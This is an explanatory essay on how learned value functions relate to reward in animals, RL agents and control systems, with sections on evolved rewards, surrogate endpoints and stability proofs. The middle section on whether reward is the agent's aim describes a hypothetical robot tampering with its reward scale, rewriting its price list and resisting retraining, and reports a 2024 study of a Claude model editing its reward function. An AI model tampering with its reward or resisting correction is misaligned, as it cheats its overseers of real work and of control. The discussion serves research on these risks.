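Werbos places the first mismatch in the mammalian brain's Primary Motivational System, which often relies on simple indicators of things that matter more to the organism. Sweetness, for example, usually indicates food energy. An animal that learned J perfectly for sweetness would work hard for a sweetener with no calories. With more experience, the animal corrects errors in J because it keeps receiving U to check J against, but it receives nothing during its life that it could use to correct U.

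Werbos also thinks that people don't automatically know their own U. He argues that a sane person gradually learns what their motivational system really rewards, and then tries to maximise it over the long term.

One system's J can become another's U. In Werbos's theory, a fast lower brain, mainly the cerebellum and a nearby structure called the olive, coordinates movement. It learns to increase the J estimated by the slower upper brain's critic. If that critic overvalues something, the lower brain will become skilled at getting it.

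For a well-understood machine, a designer can often choose U successfully. In *Controller Design (From Scratch) Using Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Lendaris and Schultz (2000) wrote three utility functions for steering a vehicle, each with additional objectives. DHP produced a different controller from each, and all three responded much as a human-designed controller might. Engineers know what good steering looks like, so they could recognise a bad result and change U. The experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody notices that an objective is missing.

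Animals have no engineer to write U for them, and nothing in nature scores their actions the way a video game awards points. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?*. The taste of an apple is just another observation, and the animal has to work out its value. That value also depends on the animal's condition, since a hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten or is nervous before an exam.

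They suggest that animals compare their present state with a desired one, called a setpoint, and that reward is the reduction in distance between the two. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A unit of water reduces the distance to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, while a unit of food reduces it to 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Once the animal has drunk enough, more water takes it away from the setpoint and the reward becomes negative.

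This is a payment for progress, but it defines a goal of its own. If dₜ is the distance at step t, the discounted total of the rewards is

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The animal can't change the distance it starts from, so maximising the total means keeping all the later distances small.

Juechems and Summerfield also propose that people learn new setpoints, such as financial stability, moral worth or professional status. Part of U would then be learned, whereas Werbos puts learned preferences in J. Behaviour alone may not show whether a learned preference belongs in U or J. Someone who works for years towards a promotion may want the status itself, or may have learned that status tends to bring other good things.

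### How evolution could supply a utility

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way to judge how its actions affect its fitness. Pain, for example, discourages many actions that would damage the body. Batali and Grundy call this innate way of judging actions a motivation system and argue that it must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

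Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated an evolving population of learning agents. As *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, each agent inherits the starting weights of two neural networks, one that chooses actions and one that evaluates the agent's situation. During the agent's life, the inherited evaluation guides changes to the action network. Populations with both evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them.

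The inherited network plays the part of J more than U, because it judges how promising a situation is. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, make the division that Werbos makes, with evolution supplying the primary reward and each agent learning its own value function. They then ask which reward would be best. For a given learning agent, fitness function F and range of environments, the optimal reward function is

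r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the whole history of the agent's life when it learns from r. The expectation averages over the environments and over chance events. F judges the life, while r only guides the learning, so the two can differ.

Their first experiment puts an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and eating satisfies its hunger for just one step. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Each life lasts 75,000 steps, and the food and water are in different corners from one life to the next.

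Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. This one gave the highest fitness:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only reward function included a penalty of this kind. The penalty had to be about the right size, because when it was too large, the agent rarely went thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

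In theory, the agents don't need a thirst penalty, because with Q-learning they would eventually learn that water is valuable for making eating possible. But an agent that takes too long to learn this misses many meals. The penalty builds the value of water into U from birth, so it doesn't have to be learned in J. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because the location changes from one life to the next. In these experiments, U contains what stays the same across environments, leaving what is specific to one environment to be learned in J.

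Another experiment produced something like play. The food was in two boxes, and an agent could eat it only on the step after opening a box. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing an agent did during that time could increase its fitness. The best reward function still penalised a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared, while agents with a reward based only on fitness had to start learning then.

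Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated when people or animals do it for its own sake. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that such behaviour doesn't depend on the animal having learned that it leads to food or meets another basic need. They therefore treat curiosity and play as primary rewards that helped ancestors to reproduce. Their experiments in small simulated worlds show that a search for fitness can produce such rewards. An agent with a built-in thirst penalty would keep walking to the water even if the rules changed so that thirst no longer prevented eating.

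### A better goal for a limited agent

The same idea applies when a designer, rather than evolution, sets an agent's goal. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a limited artificial agent can often serve its designer better by pursuing a goal different from the designer's own.

One agent is a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm appears at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears in a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. But the bird plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm can be up to eight steps away. When the worm is farther away than the bird can plan, every action looks equally good, so the bird wanders at random.

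Sorg and colleagues add a bonus of 1 − 1/c to the bird's reward, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it last took 50 steps ago earns 0.98. The bonus leads the bird to search the corridors systematically. It sometimes helped as much as letting the bird plan two steps further ahead. When the bird planned eight or more steps ahead, it could already plan perfectly and the bonus didn't help. The bonus also had no effect on a bird that didn't plan at all.

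Three further experiments used birds that could plan any distance ahead but had other limits. One could see the worm only when standing on it. Another passed through a dark room where it couldn't tell two places apart. For the third, a fan blew it away from the worm, but its model of the world assumed that the worm's location had no effect on its movements. These are the average numbers of worms per 1,000 steps:

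| Limit | Random actions | Designer's goal as reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm from a distance | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Can't tell places apart in the dark | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Has the wrong model of the fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, the reference agent can't see the worm from a distance either, but it remembers where it has looked since its last meal and plans accordingly. The bird rewarded only for worms did far worse in that task than one acting at random. In the second row, the bird with the designer's goal repeatedly entered the dark room and left on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. In the last two rows, the best reward penalised places where the bird's predictions kept failing, and the bird learned to go around them.

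Sorg and colleagues searched for each reward by simulating the agent in the environment where they would use that reward, so some of these gains could have come from fitting the reward to one task. To test this, they swapped the rewards between the dark room and fan tasks. Each worked nearly as well in the other task. A rounded version with weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05 also worked well in both.

A fifth experiment used the acrobot, a two-part arm that the designer wants to swing its tip above a line quickly. A Q-learning agent learned faster with a reward of the tip's height minus 0.1 at every step than with the usual penalty of 1 a step, except when its state representation was extremely coarse. Such a bonus can make a robot loiter near its goal. The line is at a height of 0.5, so an agent able to hold the tip just below it could collect nearly 0.4 a step forever. The reward helped despite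 this flaw, but a more capable agent might have exploited it.

Unlike potential-based shaping, these rewards can change the best policy, because an agent that can't carry out that policy may do more good by aiming at something else. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a different goal. So a U that works well for one agent may work poorly for its successor.

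Suppose the first version of the orchard robot looks only at this year's reward. It fells the young trees for a reward of 10, so the farmer adds a bonus of 12 for each year it keeps them. The robot can also prune the trees so hard that they stay young, which lowers its reward by 1. With the bonus, waiting earns 12, pruning 11 and felling 10, so the robot waits and the farmer gets her mature orchard.

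Then she installs a version that plans far ahead. Under this reward, waiting is worth 12 + 0.9 × 30 = 39, but pruning every year is worth 11/(1 − 0.9) = 110, so the new version prunes every year and keeps the trees young forever. Under the farmer's original U, that policy is worth −10, while waiting is worth 27.

### Does reward become the agent's aim?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a trained agent pursues its U at all. Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target, a view that *Two notions of a goal* discusses. His argument mainly concerns methods such as PPO, which use reward to make some actions more likely and others less likely.

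When the robot earns reward for bringing in apples, this kind of training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising ripe fruit, picking it and carrying it to the scale. This can happen without the robot thinking about the reward. The robot may end up pursuing ripe fruit or full crates, or it may not develop anything that counts as a goal.

Selecting agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward. In training, reward always came with apples, crates and readings on the scale, so selection favored agents that pursued any of these as much as agents that pursued reward itself. Evolution similarly selected for having offspring, yet it produced people who use contraception.

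*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees and holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. The clearest cases are systems that predict the total reward from each plan and choose the plan with the highest total, so they use U directly in their decisions.

Some of the disagreement is about words. A training algorithm can adjust an agent to earn more reward while the agent chooses its actions on some other basis. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once training stops, the adjustment ends and the agent only chooses actions. In a continual learner, such as a person, both processes go on at the same time.

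Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, focuses on that second case. He thinks a brain-like agent plans with its learned value function, which reward keeps correcting, so what the agent wants at a given moment is closer to J than to U, but U still influences what it will want later.

### The robot and the stone

These differences are clearer when the agent knows that its learned values disagree with U. Suppose the robot looks after a mature orchard, where each harvest earns it 3. It reads in its manual that leaving a stone on the scale for a year would earn it 10. With the stone there, it couldn't weigh any apples, and the farmer would get nothing. Picking apples every year is worth 30 in U, and leaving the stone on the scale every year is worth 100. The robot has never tried the stone, so its critic values that action at 0. What it does next depends on how it makes decisions.

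A robot that acts on stored action values keeps picking apples. Like the overtrained rats, it has information that its stored values don't reflect. If it sometimes tries actions at random, the stone's value will rise. Each year with the stone gives a target of 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37, because the robot can go back to picking the year after. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate passes 30 on the 16th try, after which the robot prefers the stone. Although reward was never its aim, continued training led it to the same behaviour as a robot that aims at reward.

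A robot that searches ahead for the highest total U puts the stone on the scale immediately, since 100 is more than 30. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne have argued that a sufficiently capable agent would seek control of its reward signal in this way. Without the manual, the robot can't tell from past experience whether it earns reward for the apples or for the reading, because the two have always matched, but it could find out by trying a stone once. If the reading determines the reward, controlling the scale is worth more than any harvest. The argument assumes that the agent plans for future reward and gives up little by running a trial. It applies less well to the first robot, which doesn't plan.

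Byrnes's kind of robot also searches ahead, but it uses its learned critic to score the outcomes it imagines. When it imagines a stone on the scale and apples rotting on the ground, the critic gives that outcome a low score because it has been trained to score picked apples highly. The robot therefore leaves the stone alone. It may also foresee that trying the stone even once would start to change its values and lead it to neglect the apples. That result is bad by its present values, so it has a reason to avoid even one trial.

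That reasoning protects the robot from a bad habit, but it could also make the robot resist a correction its owner wants. If the farmer decided to retrain it to grow pears, a robot that values apples would foresee fewer apples and might try to avoid the retraining. A critic that reward can still correct is safer in this respect, provided the reward is right.

Designers can also build a planner that evaluates every future by the utility function it holds now. Suppose the robot could rewrite its price list so that a harvest counted as 300 instead of 3. A planner that adds up future rewards would make the change. One that applies today's prices to the predicted harvests would gain nothing, because the harvests would be the same size. But this design doesn't stop the robot from using the stone, because today's formula takes its weights from the scale. To prevent that, the designer would have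 to define U in terms of the apples themselves, and she used the scale because defining U that way was hard.

Turner's position describes the first robot before its accidental trials and Byrnes's robot before any correction. Gwern's describes the robot that searches for U. Which robot a particular AI system resembles is an empirical question, and ordinary reward hacking doesn't answer it. A language model that writes the expected test answers into its code may be pursuing reward, or may have learned only to make tests pass. A better experiment would let the model choose between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting reward.

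In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game, followed by one in which it could edit its own reward function. It edited the function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This is some evidence that gaming tasks doesn't readily lead to tampering with reward, although later and more capable models may behave differently. Unlike the robot, language models have already been trained on text about rewards and AI systems that seek them before reinforcement learning begins. If ideas from that text come up early in reinforcement learning, reward can strengthen them too.

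### Looking for preferences in the critic

If a brain-like agent plans with its critic, the critic seems a natural place to look for the agent's preferences. Some researchers suggest that human preferences, too, are largely the output of a critic-like system. Inspecting one output would be easier than interpreting every habit of thought and action, and designers of a machine with such a system might be able to adjust its values directly. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared human emotions to a value function.

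Heroin is a difficult case for this proposal. Someone who has never taken it may not want to, even though his reward system would respond strongly if he did. An examiner who tested only that response would conclude that he wanted the drug. A defender of the proposal can reply that the critic also assigns low value to the consequences this person foresees, such as withdrawal and poverty. But then his preference depends on which consequences he thinks of, and the critic doesn't supply those, so examining the critic alone would miss part of why he refuses.

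Once people start a task, their behaviour can also depart from what they would value on reflection. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O’Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the brain works in two phases. People weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal. After that, they are driven mainly by progress towards it, and each step forward releases dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Someone can therefore spend hours on a game of solitaire that they would not have rated highly beforehand.

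A more balanced judgement still forms in the background. When the same activity comes up again, the person remembers that it was tiring or pointless and puts it off. On this account, asking people to choose between activities would reveal more about their long-run values than watching them finish a game. The proposal is based partly on everyday experiences, such as children's obsession with Lego. O'Reilly and colleagues built a computer model of how such a mechanism could work, but this doesn't establish that people's brains use it.

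### Where is J in a model without a critic?

A language model trained with GRPO has no critic to inspect. J still exists as the probability that the model will complete an unfinished answer correctly, and engineers can estimate it by sampling completions. But this estimate doesn't show that the model itself represents this probability internally.

Under some conditions, the model's own choices reveal part of J. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let π₀ be the starting model's probability of choosing token u after text x, π the trained model's probability, and β the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the exact optimum, then

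Q(x,u) − J(x) = β ln[π(u|x) / π₀(u|x)].

The left-hand side is the token's advantage, with the penalty included in both values. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled has an advantage of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. If a correct answer scores 1, choosing this token is worth about 7 percentage points more than average under the penalised objective. The model therefore contains information about which steps are promising, although no part of it outputs a value.

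Real training stops before reaching the optimum, and some developers leave out the penalty, so the formula is at best a rough guide. The formula also describes what training rewarded, so if a checking program accepts wrong answers, the advantages will reflect its mistakes.

Researchers can examine the network more directly with a probe, a small predictor trained on the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict from a half-finished solution whether the answer will be correct, the network holds information related to J. But the network may not use this information when it chooses the next token. The information might only reflect how hard the question is, since answers to easy questions are usually correct.

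A stronger test would change the signal, for example by lowering it partway through a sound solution. If the model then abandons its approach and tries another, the signal has at least some of the influence that a value function has on a planner. If the model carries on as before, the probe has found a forecast that has no detectable effect on whether the model changes its approach.

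## Under what conditions does the learned value stay faithful?

Inspecting a network can show that it holds a forecast, but not whether the forecast is right. A learned value is more likely to be right when the state contains all the information relevant to the future, training covers the states that the policy visits, and the controlled system is stable. Planning several steps ahead makes decisions depend less on the learned value, and comparing predictions with results can expose some of the remaining errors. Mathematicians have proved results about each of these conditions, usually for simpler systems than those engineers build.

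### The state carries everything that matters

Suppose in the farmer's records, mature orchards with green leaves were always healthy and worth 30. Those with yellow leaves had diseased roots, gave one last harvest and were worth 3. A critic whose only input is leaf colour predicts both values correctly. A salesman now offers a spray that turns yellow leaves green without curing the roots. The critic assigns a sprayed orchard a value of 30, so a farmer who relies on it would pay up to 27 for a treatment that is worth nothing.

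As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, more training on the old records wouldn't help. Once someone has used the spray, two orchards that look the same can have different futures, and only their histories distinguish them. A state is complete when adding the history would not improve the prediction of what comes next. This is the Markov property, and the guarantee behind the Bellman equation depends on it.

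Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for a later outcome, such as survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The most demanding part is that, among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment must make no further difference:

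P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

This condition is the Markov property with the treatment as the history. Leaf colour does not satisfy it, because among orchards with green leaves, the sprayed ones do worse than the unsprayed ones.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how much harm a bad surrogate can do. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The investigators selected patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, then randomly gave them the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Most of the additional deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

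Researchers can check Prentice's criterion only in trials that also measure the final outcome. Even if a surrogate meets the criterion for one drug, the next drug may cause harm in a way that doesn't affect the surrogate.

Using more short-term measurements makes the state more complete. In 2019 Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a surrogate index, the expected long-term outcome given a set of early outcomes. In a Californian job-training experiment, they found that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The method assumes that the programme affects later employment only through the early employment measured in those records.

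That assumption is implausible for a treatment that continues after the experiment ends, such as a daily medicine or a permanent change to a website. In 2023 Allen Tran, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus proposed using value functions for such treatments. A short experiment measures how the state changes from one step to the next, with and without the treatment, and a value function for each condition extends those changes into the future.

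For example, suppose a fertiliser raises the harvest from 3 to 3.6 but kills 5 per cent of the trees each year. A one-year trial that measured only the harvest would favour it. But if the farmer also records the dead trees, she can calculate that the fertilised orchard is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 24.8, compared with 30 without fertiliser. The calculation still depends on a complete state. If the fertiliser also left salt in the soil that killed trees after five years, and nobody measured the salt, the calculation would leave out those deaths.

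*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) studies neural critics for problems where part of the state is hidden. The critic receives a "superstate" in place of the hidden state, and the paper bounds its average squared error over the situations the policy encounters. This error is relative to the exact solution for the superstate, so the bound doesn't cover mistakes caused by information missing from the superstate.

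An engineer can look for a missing variable by grouping the critic's prediction errors by something that isn't in the state, such as whether anyone has sprayed the orchard. If the average error differs between the groups, the state is incomplete. This works only for recorded variables.

### Training covers the states the policy visits

In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved the main positive result about training a critic on its own estimates. It covers TD(λ) when the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features, the policy doesn't change, and the data come from following that policy. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the weights converge. The final value error is at most

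(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. Both errors are averages over states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one.

The parameter λ sets how much the training target relies on observed utility and how much on the critic's own estimate. The target that uses n steps of actual utility gets a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 0.5, for instance, the one-step target gets half the weight, the two-step target a quarter and so on. These are the results for the critic that values the mature orchard at 20 instead of 30, with γ = 0.9:

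| λ | Target | Share of the critic's error left in the target | Limit on the final error, as a multiple of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 21.8 | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 25.3 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 0 | 1 |

The share in the third column, κ, explains the values in the fourth. Training stops changing the critic when the critic is the best available fit to its own targets. Its error is then at most the best possible error plus κ times its own error, so it can't exceed the best possible error divided by 1 − κ. Because the two parts of the error are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives a lower limit of 1/√(1 − κ²) times the best possible error, or about 2.3 times for λ = 0.

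The proof needs data from the policy itself because the next state then has the same long-run distribution as the current one. Averaging over next states therefore can't increase the weighted error. The farmer's records for the ornamental trees didn't meet this condition because they kept returning to the first year and never reached the second.

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks. In the same paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic that diverges even on data from its own policy. Many neural critics train successfully in practice, but there is no comparable proof that they will. The claim that frequent visits lead to better decisions is also partly conjecture. Bertsekas calls it "plausible" that a critic trained by simulation will be most accurate in the states that matter most, because the simulation visits them most often.

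The policy also changes during training, so the critic's estimates can lag behind it. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) accounts for this lag. Its main theorem assumes that the data cover the relevant states and that the critic can represent the value of every policy exactly. Even then, some error remains from the lag, limited batch sizes, and PPO's own approximations. If the critic can't represent every value exactly, there is a further error that more training doesn't remove. This error also affects how far each update moves the policy, and therefore how far the critic lags behind.

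Data from the current policy contain little information about the alternatives. Suppose the farmer keeps exactly 10 hectares of mature trees every year, and her critic estimates their value as a × hectares + b. Their true value is 300. Setting a = 30 and b = 0 fits her records perfectly, but so does setting a = 0 and b = 300, which implies that another hectare is worth nothing. If she kept 9 hectares in some years and 11 in others, only the first setting would fit.

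The training data must vary enough to determine the critic's weights, a requirement engineers call persistence of excitation. *Adaptive Dynamic Programming (ADP) For Feedback Control Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Lewis, refers to this requirement throughout and also compares training over a whole region of states with training along a single path. The two give the same result for linear systems if the path varies enough. In a nonlinear system, a path can vary enough to determine every weight and still miss regions where the critic is wrong. Engineers can check whether the data determine all the weights, and can watch for a policy that starts visiting states rare in the training data.

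### The controlled system is stable

An autopilot should return an aircraft to level flight after a gust. A common way to prove that a system settles at its target is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. One example is the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum comes to rest.

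When J measures undiscounted cost, the exact J can serve as a Lyapunov function. The Bellman equation sets J equal to the current cost plus J at the next state, so J falls at each step by the cost of that step. It keeps falling as long as every state except the target has a positive cost.

A discount can break this. Suppose each unit of pests does 1 of damage a year, and the pests grow by 5 per cent a year if left alone. Spraying costs 19 per unit and wipes them out by next year, so the total with this year's damage is 20 per unit. With γ = 0.9, never spraying costs 1/(1 − 0.9 × 1.05), or about 18.2 per unit. The best policy is therefore to leave the pests alone, and J, though finite and exact, rises with them by 5 per cent a year forever.

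In *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026) give a condition that rules this out. Suppose each step costs at least *a* times the distance from the target, and the total cost is at most *b* times that distance. Then the optimal policy brings the system to the target for any γ above 1 − *a*/*b*. For the pests, *a* is 1 and *b* is 20, so γ must be above 0.95. This is stricter than necessary, because spraying becomes the better choice once γ passes about 0.905. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a local version, in which the exact discounted J falls along the optimal policy's path and the state approaches the target exponentially fast.

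For a fixed policy in a linear system with quadratic costs, the Bellman equation is itself a Lyapunov equation, as Lewis shows. Suppose a state x would grow by a fifth at each step, but the controller subtracts kx. Each step costs x² plus the square of the correction. Then J = px², where

p = 1 + k² + (1.2 − k)²p.

With k = 0.7, the state halves at every step and p is about 2. With k = 0.1, the state grows by 10% at every step, and solving the equation gives p ≈ −4.8. Positive costs can't add up to a negative total, so a negative p shows that the policy doesn't stabilise the system.

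*Discrete-Time Nonlinear HJB Solution Using Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Al-Tamimi, Lewis and Abu-Khalaf, 2008) proves that, when values are computed exactly, HDP's estimates converge to J and its policies converge to the optimal one for general nonlinear systems. *Optimal Controller Design Algorithm For Non-Affine in Input Discrete-Time Nonlinear System* (Al-Tamimi, 2012) extends the proof to systems where the control's effect on the next state need not be linear.

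The proof starts from an estimate of zero. After i sweeps, the estimate is the lowest possible cost of the next i steps. Costs are never negative, so the estimate never falls from one sweep to the next. It is also bounded above, because the proof assumes that some policy brings the system to the target at a finite total cost. The estimate therefore converges, and its limit satisfies the Bellman equation.

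Both papers assume that every sweep solves its equations exactly, which a neural network rarely does. In Lewis's slides, the four largest weights of the critic learned for a simulated aircraft came within 3 per cent of the exact solution. This was an easy case because the aircraft model was linear and the critic was quadratic, so the critic could represent the value function J exactly.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee stability during learning. Al-Tamimi points out that the intermediate estimates aren't the true costs of the policies derived from them, so they aren't Lyapunov functions and those policies may be unstable. Policy iteration, which computes the full value of each policy before improving it, can avoid this problem if it starts with a stabilising policy. Granzotto, Lindamulage De Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Policy iteration*, give conditions under which every later policy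 is stable too. They also found a case where the method can't continue because one of its minimisation problems has no solution, and modified the method to prevent this.

Later work relaxes the assumption of endless, perfect sweeps in several ways. Granzotto and colleagues (2026) prove that an engineer can stop after finitely many sweeps and still have a stabilising policy. The sweeps end when the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold, which can depend on the state. Each sweep must still be exact, although their numerical results suggest small computing errors do little harm.

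*Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) proves that the estimates converge to J even with an error in every sweep, as long as the errors shrink to zero. The guarantees are weaker when the errors don't shrink. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, policy iteration that starts close enough to the solution reduces old errors by a constant factor in each round, so small new errors can't build up without limit.

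*Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (Meng, Wang and Zhao, 2025) allows for errors in both the critic and a model learned from data. It proves that the state ends up within some distance of the target, and that a suitable discount factor γ lets training start from an unstable policy. If the model's error is at most ε and the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, the paper bounds the resulting error in the optimal value by γLε/(1 − γ). The proof assumes that the predicted and actual states differ by at most ε at every later step. That is reasonable if each prediction starts from a fresh measurement, but errors could accumulate over a long prediction.

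Another approach is to get stability from a known Lyapunov function rather than from the critic. *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints* (Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif, 2026) starts with a stabilising controller and its Lyapunov function. The method uses the critic to find actions with lower long-run cost, but a penalty that grows without limit rules out any action that would not reduce the Lyapunov function fast enough. The state then ends up near the target even if the critic is badly wrong. In simulations from a range of starting points, the method had a lower total cost than the original controller. However, it does not make the critic accurate, and the engineer has to find the Lyapunov function first.

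While an undiscounted controller is running, an engineer can check whether the estimated cost-to-go falls at each step by about the stage cost just incurred. If the estimate keeps falling by less, either the critic is wrong or the system isn't heading for its target.

### Decisions look further ahead

A decision-maker with a good model can rely less on the critic by planning ℓ steps ahead and using the critic only for the states at the end. If the planning is exact and the critic's value error is at most ε, the bound on the loss becomes

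2γˡε / (1 − γ), with l = ℓ.

Planning ℓ steps ahead gives the same choice as making ℓ − 1 exact sweeps of value iteration and then choosing greedily. Each sweep multiplies the critic's largest error by at most γ, so the one-step bound shrinks by a factor of γ^(ℓ−1). With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of at most ε, the bound falls from 18ε with one step to about 7ε with ten.

In the orchard, a critic that started by valuing every state at 0 needed five sweeps before waiting looked better than felling. A farmer could make the right choice with that critic before any sweeps if she planned six years ahead. If her critic still valued a mature orchard at 30 after the disease, she would have to plan 29 years ahead to see that she should fell the trees, even if she knew that harvests had fallen to 1.

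The computation needed for exact planning grows quickly with the number of decisions. With two actions, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten decisions, and random events add many more possibilities. Rollout needs less computation. For each available action, it simulates taking that action once and then following a simple base policy. Bertsekas describes this as a single step of policy iteration. With exact simulations, the resulting policy is at least as good as the base policy. He reports that it often does far better in practice, and that rollout suits problems whose details change over time because it computes values as needed.

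If the base policy is the tenant who picks half of each crop, waiting still looks better than felling (13.5 against 10). If a full harvest is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability, a single simulation is typically off by about 3, almost enough to reverse the choice. Averaging 16 simulations reduces the typical error to about 0.8.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, combines search with a learned critic. One output of its network picks out promising moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from the positions that the search reaches. The search follows a few lines of play deeply instead of examining all of them, so the ℓ-step bound doesn't apply directly. Search still greatly improved play in experiments with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the network's top-ranked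 move. On that scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four.

The rules of Go give AlphaZero a perfect model, which most problems lack. Suppose a model misjudges the one-step value of an action by up to δ. Repeating the argument with this error included gives a bound of

2 / (1 − γ) × [γˡε + (1 − γˡ) × δ / (1 − γ)].

The bracket is a weighted average of the critic's error and the model's accumulated error, and longer planning shifts the weight from the first to the second. These are the bounds for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1:

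| Steps of planning | Exact model | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 15.9 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 33.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 37.6 |

Planning further ahead improves the bound only if δ is less than a tenth of ε. MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its own model, fits this pattern. More search kept improving its play in Go, but in Atari games the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. DeepMind's researchers suggested that MuZero's model of the Atari games may have been less accurate.

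A planner should compare its model's predictions with what happens several steps later. Another warning sign is a preferred action that keeps changing as the planner looks further ahead. Either a poor critic or a poor model could cause this, so the change alone doesn't show which one to repair.

### Predictions are checked against outcomes

The most direct test of a critic is to record its estimate for a state, run the policy from there, and add up the discounted utility that results. A single total depends on luck, but the average over many runs approaches the policy's true value. The test doesn't require a model and works even when the state is incomplete. A critic is calibrated if, among all the states it values at 20, the later totals average 20, and likewise for every other value.

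The test can take a long time. With γ = 0.9, the first 22 years of harvests make up about 90 per cent of a mature orchard's value. With γ = 0.99, reaching the same share takes 230 years. If the tester fills in the rest with the critic's own estimate, the test partly compares the critic with itself.

Random variation in harvests also makes small errors hard to detect. If each harvest is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability, the discounted totals for separate orchards have a standard deviation of about 6.9. The farmer would need results from nearly 50 orchards to detect that a critic's estimate was 2 too high.

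A calibrated critic can still be useless for decisions. If half of the standing orchards are healthy and worth 30, and the other half are diseased and worth 3, a critic that values them all at 16.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't help a buyer choose between them. The tester has to look within groups, for example by comparing the results for sprayed and unsprayed orchards.

Calibration tests also miss states that the policy never visits. Suppose the farmer could replant with pears, which are worth 50, but her critic values them at 20. She keeps her apples, which the critic correctly values at 30, and every prediction she checks is right. If the critic had valued pears at 70, she would have planted them and discovered the mistake. A greedy policy therefore tends to expose overestimates and hide underestimates, a problem that a pessimistic critic makes worse.

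The farmer can find such errors only by planting a few pear trees or learning from someone who has. She also needs new totals whenever she changes her policy.

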